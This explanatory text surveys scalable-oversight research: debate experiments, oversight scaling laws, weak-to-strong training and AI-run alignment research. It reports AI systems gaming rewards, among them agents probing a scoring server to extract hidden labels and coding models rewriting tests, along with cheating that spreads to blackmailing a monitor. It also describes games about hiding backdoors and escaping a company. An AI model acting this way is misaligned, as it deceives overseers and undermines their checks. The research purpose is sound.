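Most research on weak judges uses two fixed formats. In consultancy, researchers assign a strong model one of two possible answers to a question, and the model argues for it whether or not it is right. The judge asks questions for a few rounds and then picks an answer. In debate, two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers. In each round, both write at the same time and can see only the earlier rounds. The judge decides after about three rounds.

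Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, and supported it with a result from complexity theory. Suppose, for example, that a judge must decide whether White can force a win within 20 moves. A single adviser can't show the judge every line of play, because there are far too many. Two debaters can instead play out one line, with the one who believes the claim as White and the other as Black. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see whether White wins in time. If both debaters play perfectly, White does so if and only if the claim is true.

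A judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in NP with one adviser who supplies a certificate. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) state this result as DEBATE = PSPACE in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The result covers games that end within a modest number of moves, but games of generalised chess can last longer.

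The theorem assumes that one debater argues for the truth without mistakes, but real debaters can miss things. Two copies of KataGo debating whether a ring of stones was safe would probably both overlook the capture. A lying debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and later theoretical work tries to design debates that avoid it. Whether debate helps actual models and judges therefore has to be tested by experiment.

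### When debate beat a single adviser

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and four AI models acted as judges. On some sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and could quote passages from it that a tool confirmed as genuine. On the others, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

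Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right 50% of the time. People deciding whether to use debate also want to know whether the judge would do as well alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
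|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most when the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote. Even then, every judge did better by reading the article itself. When the judge lacked only skill, as an official might with a very capable adviser, debate helped little or not at all. More rounds of debate didn't help.

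Kenton and colleagues also ran versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it thought was right. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judges were as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they noticed the debater's mistakes much more often, but also rejected more of its correct answers.

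Suppose a consultant is right on 84 of 100 questions and the judge accepts every answer. Her judgments are 84% accurate, and 84% of the answers she approves are right. If a debate leads her to accept 70 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, her accuracy falls to 80%, but 92% of the answers she approves are right. Developers who reward a system for approved answers may prefer her judgments after the debate, although someone who wants the most correct answers would prefer that she accept everything.

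*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a second model helps a weak judge. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides for itself whether to agree. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the judge gave better verdicts than when it heard only the proposer. Its score, which averages how well it identifies right and wrong solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because it approved fewer wrong solutions.

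In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges in these pairings also did much less of their own checking once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Judges in the successful pairings tested the disagreement, for example by running the input that the critic claimed would break the program. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent criticism. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether a critic beats the judge, but that test needs problems with known answers. They also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that they don't know whether it holds for fuzzier tasks.

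In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

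The headline overstates this result. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, for whom 57.6% is about one and a half standard errors above guessing. The group also started below 50%, so a debate that confused people into choosing at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so choosing at random would not have raised its accuracy. Carro and colleagues add that the benefit of debate carried over to related claims, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was well within the range of chance. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when several people voted after the debate.

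Among the AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both started out far more accurate than the human judges, so debate had less room to help.

Another option is to have the two advisers resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge can follow a step-by-step agreement more easily than a sophisticated argument. But if both advisers make the same mistake, the judge hears no objection to it.

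### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They had many pairs of models play four games and gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates chatbots using people's comparisons of their answers.

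| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest of the four rates, but a judge guessing at random would be right in half of such debates. All four fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger.

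These estimates already allow for a chain of intermediate models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Adding steps helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose a task favours the Guard so much that it beats an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time. Against a system 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With a model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

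The games differ in who benefits from greater ability. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at fooling the judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more, mostly because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked, not ones that were harder to spot. The figures are rough guides because Engels and colleagues fitted simple lines to results from a limited set of models, and role-playing an escape in a story is very different from a real escape.

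### Accepting only on passed checks

Two proposals from autumn 2026 try to rely less on the judge's impression of an argument. Both borrow from interactive proofs, in which a weak "verifier" questions a powerful but untrusted "prover". The verifier chooses its questions so that a false claim will probably fail at least one of them.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a long schedule contains a conflict. She picks requirements at random and checks each against fixed records of speakers and rooms. Each pass adds evidence, and she accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a preset level. She rejects it if any check fails or if she runs out of time. Only passed checks count as evidence, so a persuasive explanation cannot get a schedule accepted. If she knows how often a check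 can miss a false claim, she can limit the chance of ever accepting one, whatever the model does.

The number of random checks needed depends on what share of the requirements a false claim must break. If one of 20 requirements is broken, it would take 59 random checks, with repeats allowed, to cut the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 would be quicker. If a false claim always breaks at least a tenth of the requirements, 29 checks are enough, even for a schedule with 100,000 requirements. If a claimed forced win in 20 moves failed in only one of its countless lines, random checks would almost certainly miss the fault, but a good debater could point straight to it.

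Reviewers also make mistakes. If the organiser wrongly fails 2% of requirements that are met, a perfect schedule has only a 56% chance of passing all 29 checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that many small checks beat one large review with the same total effort only if each small check is sufficiently easier. They have not tried the method on people. In simulations where one AI model questioned another about difficult exam questions, the answers that were not revised were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

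The guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false, so they are no help with the ministry's choice of schedule.

### Questioning a model that can't remember the last question

Guan and colleagues use the ability of a checker who runs an AI model to save a copy of its state and restore it later. The checker can ask the model a question, rewind it to the saved state and ask another, so the second answer can't depend on the first question. Police officers similarly question suspects separately so that they can't adjust their stories to each other.

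Suppose an adviser has read 1,000 reports of past protests and claims that most of them began over fuel prices. An official reading the reports herself would find this in only 400. To turn 400 into a majority, the adviser must misreport at least 101, so if the official checks 29 reports at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding a false entry. With only 1,000 reports, the adviser could write down how it classified each one before the official chose which to check.

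The new protocol is for records too long for the checker to read. The model works out its whole record and encodes it so that an inconsistency anywhere shows up in many places. The checker then asks for a few entries and compares some of them with the original evidence. It rewinds the model between questions so that the model can't tailor one answer to another, which makes the check work as if the model had written the whole record down in advance.

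Unlike debate, the method doesn't need a truthful model, but it does need a robust conclusion, meaning one that would stay the same if a small share of the underlying answers changed. If 499 reports had begun over fuel prices, two false entries would create a majority, and a small sample would almost certainly miss them. The guarantee also fails if the model has memory outside the checker's control, such as a file where it can leave itself notes.

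Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six visible pixels. They polled it many times on different pixels of the same image. In the largest test, computing the answer directly took about 67 million polls. The checker needed about 76 polls and an eighth of the time, while the prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. The test involved no language model or human judgement.

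A person's judgement could replace the digit program, but the protocol would treat that judgement as correct. It would check whether an adviser had accurately predicted how an official would classify each report. If the official systematically mistook wage protests for fuel protests, the protocol would confirm a conclusion based on her mistake.

### A hidden answer and no answer

Researchers can hide an answer only if somebody has already established it. Questions with established answers tend to have evidence an adviser can show and a judge can check, such as a quotation, a counterexample or a line of play. In Kenton and colleagues' tests, debate helped less when the debaters had no hidden article to quote from. On an unsettled question, there may be even less to show, and debate could turn into the exchange of general principles that defeated the beginner in the second chess game.

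Most of the tests also offer two answers, one of which is right. A debate between one-year and three-year subsidy schedules may leave out a better plan, such as keeping the subsidy only for buses. When the choice depends on what the ministers value, neither debater is defending a correct answer.

The advisers in these experiments may be easier to resist than those that officials will meet. Developers had trained most of the models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect this makes them worse at defending wrong answers. None of the debate experiments described above trained its debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that did train debaters to win, using a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

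Hidden-answer tests are therefore better at ruling methods out than at approving them. If officials can't tell which of two advisers is right on questions with known answers and plenty of evidence, there is little reason to expect them to do so on the subsidy. Even if they can, the ministry still has to judge how similar the two kinds of question are.

The ministry could narrow the difference by testing its officials on questions that nobody can answer yet. Two advisers could debate whether bus fares will rise by more than 10% next year, and the ministry could record which side each official believes, then wait to see which side was right. After a few dozen such questions, the ministry would have some idea of how well its officials judge debates about the near future.

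## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Debate is meant to make a weak judge more reliable. Developers would need a judge less if a system trained only on questions with known answers also did well on questions where nobody knows the answer. They already train systems on checkable problems in mathematics, programming and games, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The system attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more common. The hope is that a system that learns to reason carefully about equations will reason carefully about fuel subsidies too. It should also be honest, because bluffing gains nothing when a program checks the answer.

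### A strong student and a weak teacher

Researchers at OpenAI first studied a related question, whether a system can become better than the judge who trains it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used a small AI model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the strong model on the correct answers to get a ceiling for how well it could do.

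They summarise each result as the "performance gap recovered":

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, which gives 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0. The student can beat its teacher, possibly because it already learned the skill from the huge amount of text it trained on and the labels only need to show it which task to do.

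Burns and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task. In 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the model chose between two answers. In chess puzzles from the website Lichess, it had to find the first move of the solution. In reward modelling, it predicted which chatbot replies people preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
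| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training through two models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student first on conversations without ratings |

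With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. This may be because weak labels are worse in chess, where a random guess among 30 legal moves is right about once in 30, compared with half the time for a choice between two answers. Training through intermediate models made the gap between each teacher and its student smaller. This kept accuracy rising with the student's size in chess, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

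The student beat its teacher in almost every setting, so anyone without an answer key might have thought the method worked well. Burns and colleagues could tell how much of its ability the student was failing to use only because they could measure its full ability. They also used correct answers while developing their remedies, though they held back the largest model and about half of the language tasks for a later test. No remedy worked everywhere, and rewarding confidence sometimes made results worse, for example on some tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels. A developer with no answer key would have to guess which remedy suits the task.

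The reward modelling result was the weakest, and it is the most relevant to an adviser trained on officials' approval. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and so may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's. Many of the test tasks had also probably appeared in some form in the text the models first trained on, while a superhuman skill might not have. AI agents now do research aimed at raising the score, but nobody can calculate it for the ministry's question, because calculating the ceiling requires correct answers.

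### From mathematics to conversation

Weak-to-strong experiments keep the task the same and make the labels worse, but testing whether checkable training carries over requires keeping the labels good and changing the task. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Every version trained on 5,000 prompts with the same method, and only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward differed. A verifier rewarded final answers that matched the known one. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the whole reply without seeing the known answer.

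| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers. The last two give the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply to another system's.

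Training on mathematics carried over to other tasks. It achieved 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. It also raised programming scores by 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training carried over to mathematics at least as well, nearly matching training with the verifier without using any correct answers.

The open-ended scores measure which reply an AI judge prefers, so a reward model trained on similar preferences has an advantage. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores (8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for chat training on AlpacaEval 2) but ranked the two in the same order. The gap also remained on Arena-Hard when the scoring discounted length and formatting, so longer replies don't explain it. But the experiments with human approval showed that a preferred reply can still be wrong,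 so these results aren't evidence that either kind of training gives truer answers to questions without a known answer.

Results also vary between models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that success in the training subject doesn't reliably predict how performance changes on other tasks.

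They explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose that before training, a model calculates on 30% of problems, tries special cases on 20% and asks for missing information on 50%. Mathematics exercises supply all the necessary information, so training rewards only the first two strategies. In the idealised version of their theory, those two grow to 60% and 40%, keeping the same ratio, and the third disappears. If the model treats a new task like the exercises, its chance of choosing the right strategy doubles from 30% to 60% when the task needs calculation, but falls from 50% to zero when it needs to ask for missing information.

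Some of the evidence fits this simplified theory. Over 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) similarly reports that a preference for certain general strategies carried over from artificial puzzles to mathematics, but accurate execution still needed practice in the subject.

*ChessArena* (2025) reports that training a model on chess raised its score on a set of logic puzzles from 25.9 to 48, with possible small losses on some other tests. Logic puzzles also have answer keys, so this is transfer from one checkable task to another.

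### When the model learns to cheat

A verifier encourages honesty only if the system can't pass it by cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where cheating is possible and easy to detect. The model must combine some numbers to reach a target, for instance by writing an arithmetic expression in one file, while a second file contains the test. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, but the researchers separately check the expression against the original puzzle.

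Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other six on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these examples contained cheating, because the researchers had kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do. Several of the six models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one cheated in 96% of its final attempts.

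The cheating spread to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor classed as cheating rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The models also switched from rewriting the tests to writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible ones. They seem to have learned to pursue a high score rather than to repeat one trick. The monitor's agreement with human judgments was only moderate to substantial, so the percentages are approximate. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the habit spreads beyond code.

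In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that training on coding tasks can affect behaviour outside code. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then tested it in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Misbehaviour in these scenarios increased only in runs that learned to cheat.

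The spread could be prevented. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that hadn't learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach a model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful to developers. The model adopted this view and kept it under hostile questioning. After learning to cheat, however, it behaved worse than cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across its runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

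The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and an AI system judged the behaviour. But it gives a good reason not to predict how a system will generalise from its stated beliefs. The researchers had more success when they introduced a link the model didn't already make. After reading documents that associated cheating with a particular style of ethical reasoning, a model that learned to cheat adopted that style.

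Khalifa and colleagues kept cheating near zero by removing the dishonest examples before training, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly. But they identified those examples by checking each expression against the puzzle. A developer training an adviser on subsidy memos would have no equivalent way to find the memos that had fooled their reviewers.

### Validating a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues explain why this problem is hard to avoid. They distinguish the true task, which people want done, from a training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to score. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that does well on the proxy may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty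 well, it may only have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

To find out whether the proxy works, someone has to compare performance on it with performance on the true task. If people could score the true task reliably, they could have trained on it directly, though the proxy might still take less effort. If they can't, they need either a better way to judge the true task, perhaps through debate or another form of scalable oversight, or enough understanding of how training generalises to predict the result without measuring it.

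Solving chess puzzles is a natural proxy for playing well, and in chess the two can be compared. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that a small model trained on puzzles found the right first move 70.3% of the time, against 53.6% for a larger language model trained on chess, although the two faced different samples of puzzles. The small model can't generalise beyond puzzles, so its score is little evidence of general understanding of chess. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) describes a direct way to measure how much of an improvement on puzzles carries over to games, by using the same engine to score a model's moves in both. In most fields, the gap between performance on a proxy and performance on the real task is far harder to estimate.

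Researchers could still use tasks with answers to test how well they can predict carryover. Before each of 30 training runs, they could write down whether a skill will carry over to a second checkable task, then check the prediction. If they were right every time, the rule for clean records would put their error rate below about 10% for tasks of that kind. Tasks without answers aren't a random sample of that kind, though, and whatever makes them uncheckable may also change how training carries over. Cheng and colleagues got opposite results from identical training data, which suggests that even 30 correct predictions in a row would be difficult at present.

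### Has broad training carried over so far?

Some people expect that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 conversation between Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for this view. Today's models already write well, even though nobody can write down a rule for good writing.

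Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can usually recognise good prose. Models probably write well because developers trained them on feedback about similar writing, not because they were trained on mathematics. Developers do use such feedback. *Writing-Zero* (2025), for example, describes training a separate model to judge creative writing, since no rule could supply the reward. The quality of models' writing is therefore weak evidence of how they will perform on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

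Those who expect training to carry over also have evidence from test scores. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) cites findings that models' scores on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tests rise and fall together, and that a first stage of training on mathematics alone brought gains in several fields. The correlation suggests a shared ability. But larger models generally have more training of every kind, which would also make the scores rise together, and the correlation covers tests with answer keys, not open-ended tasks.

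Yin and colleagues' results test more directly whether training on more subjects helps. They compared their model with General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects. General-Reasoner-4B scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 29.9 from training on 5,000 mathematics problems. Changing the reward raised the score much more than adding checkable questions did. However, this is one small model, tested on single replies without extended reasoning. Companies train much larger systems on many more kinds of task, including long ones, and their results may differ.

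The research agents that wrote papers the human authors rejected fit the same pattern, since they had completed all the engineering, which was the part with clear tests. Optimists could reasonably answer that judgement is improving too and will catch up. Results from later models will show whether they are right about tasks that people can supervise, but better marks from reviewers won't be enough to show this for tasks that are hard to supervise.

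The ministry would face this problem if a company offered it an adviser trained on thousands of resolved forecasts. Some of the adviser's accuracy might come from copying market prices, so officials could ask the company to predict how far the adviser's score would fall without those prices, and then to run the test. An accurate prediction would be some evidence that the company understands what the adviser has learned from its training, at least for questions whose answers eventually become known.

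## Can alignment research done by AI be checked without trusting its author?

Predicting what an AI system will do outside its training is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to tell whether they do. AI companies now have their own systems do much of this work. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that people wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that the company's model Claude now writes almost all of it. Claude also does most of the transcript reading for tests. The company has to decide whether to believe the results, much as the ministry does with its adviser. But the company is asking whether its next AI system is safe, and its adviser may be an earlier version of that system.

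### Experiments, proofs and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts alignment research by how people can check it. They can check some of it by experiment. If a researcher claims that a training method makes a model lie less often, other people can train a model that way and count the lies. They can check other work with mathematics and logic, such as the theorem about what a judge can learn from two perfect debaters. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, without seeing the answer afterwards. Examples include deciding which dangers to prepare for and judging whether a large collection of test results adds up to a good case that a system is safe.

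Experiments are easiest to judge when researchers only want to raise a number. In most science, somebody also has to decide whether the experiment was a good one and what its result means. Carlsmith thinks physicists and biologists have done this well enough, for long enough, to justify optimism about experimental alignment research. He is much less confident about conceptual work, because people still disagree widely about philosophy, politics and the long-term future after generations of argument. He thinks today's AI systems are already decent at philosophy, so he worries less about their ability than about how anyone would check the results.

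Work can move from one group to another. Carlsmith notes that discussions of how to oversee stronger systems used to be more theoretical, and that researchers have become better able to test the ideas as AI systems have improved.

Carlsmith also separates checking a piece of work from checking how it was produced. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can examine its contents or find out who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both. A researcher reading a colleague's paper normally has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer. She has less reason to believe this of an AI system, so she has to rely more on checking the work itself.

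### Seven red lines

John Wentworth, who argued that buyers miss the flaws in their fridges, thinks people will miss the flaws in AI-written alignment research too. His post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client doesn't understand. Wentworth expects anyone who outsources alignment research without understanding it to be in the client's position.

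Wentworth gives an example from the time when language models mostly continued whatever text they received. Someone asks a model whether people will be pleased with the results of a plan it has suggested, and the model produces the sort of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't planning to deceive anyone, so their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. Nobody has noticed that the answer wasn't a prediction of whether people would be pleased. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

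The client can't correct such a mistake by trying again, because she doesn't know she has made one. She can't solve the problem by hiring a better expert either, since it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fool. Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to first learn as much as they can about alignment. He thinks even partial understanding would help.

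Leike's plan partly meets this objection, because the client would be an expert. He wants to build a system that is about as good at alignment research as people are, and that they have reason to trust. Human researchers could read its work because it would be in their own field. This system, rather than a superhuman one, could then work on how to align superhuman systems, and it could solve that problem if people could have.

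Wentworth argues that people's existing expertise is the wrong kind for checking this research. They would need to know how to align systems much smarter than themselves, and they have had no such systems to learn from. Carlsmith adds that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so reading a paper carefully may not settle whether it is right.

The two sides also disagree about what developers would be rewarding. *A minimal viable product for alignment* first set out Leike's plan in 2022, and one commenter objected that training a system to produce proposals that impress reviewers also trains it to fool them. Far more proposals look right than are right, so a system that searches only for ones that look right will usually find a bad one. Another commenter replied that the same argument would apply to human authors, who do sometimes produce good work. The response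 was that a human author can examine her own reasoning as she works and reject many bad ideas before a reviewer sees them. On this view, reviewers of human research have always relied partly on the author's honesty, and training for approval makes that honesty less reliable.

A critical review of Wentworth's post points out that if people couldn't recognise a good solution, even someone who had solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone. The reviewer thinks cautious developers could get something useful from AI-written proposals if they moved in small steps and examined each one at length. A reckless company might instead ask its own AI for a plan and carry out whatever it suggested.

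### Nine agents and one score

Experiments can test part of this disagreement. Leike points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, including weak-to-strong training, where the score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, including Leike, gave this problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using labels from a model about an eighth of its size. The agents worked in separate, isolated computing environments but shared their findings and code. The researchers kept the correct labels out of these environments, so an agent could check its predictions only by sending them to a separate server, which returned a score.

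Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of agent work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they were free to invent new methods while the two researchers were tuning existing ones. The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction. Otherwise, they soon settled on the same few ideas.

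The researchers could still follow the agents' methods. One, which scored 0.75, looks at which training examples the strong model treats as similar. It then favours examples whose weak labels match those of their neighbours, and trains on the better half. The researchers call this idea alien, but say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

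Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming problems to see whether they depended on one dataset, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgments well enough, but they didn't test this.

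### Tricks that nobody expected

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of these groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests and ran the code to get the labels directly. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

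The agents even extracted hidden labels from the scoring server. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two answers each, the weak teacher gets 60% right, and a model trained on correct labels gets 80%. One more right answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the score by 0.005. An agent can change one answer, submit again and tell from the score whether the new answer is right. The agents did this for the five answers they were least sure of. Five answers would hardly affect the result, but 1,000 more submissions would reveal the whole answer key.

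The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating. When they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers had also set aside test questions that differed from the training ones, such as harder programming problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data did well on those too. They therefore used only the chat data for the main result.

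The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, since the agents could submit as often as they liked and so partly tuned their methods to the test. The best method's success on two other subjects is better evidence that it does something useful. The tricks also support Wentworth's view to some extent, because the researchers were experts who had designed the problem themselves and still did not foresee how an agent could appear to solve it.

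### Ten failures and twenty-eight researchers

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had stricter checks. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already had tests for, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, obeying instructions an attacker hid in a document, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

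Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

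The share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26%, for agreeing with users' mistakes, to 96%, for reward hacking. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better on almost every problem in audits by Petri, a program that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

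For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, every human proposal either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's other abilities. One round of feedback might have fixed some of these proposals. The agents' figure is also inflated by luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above that method's true value.

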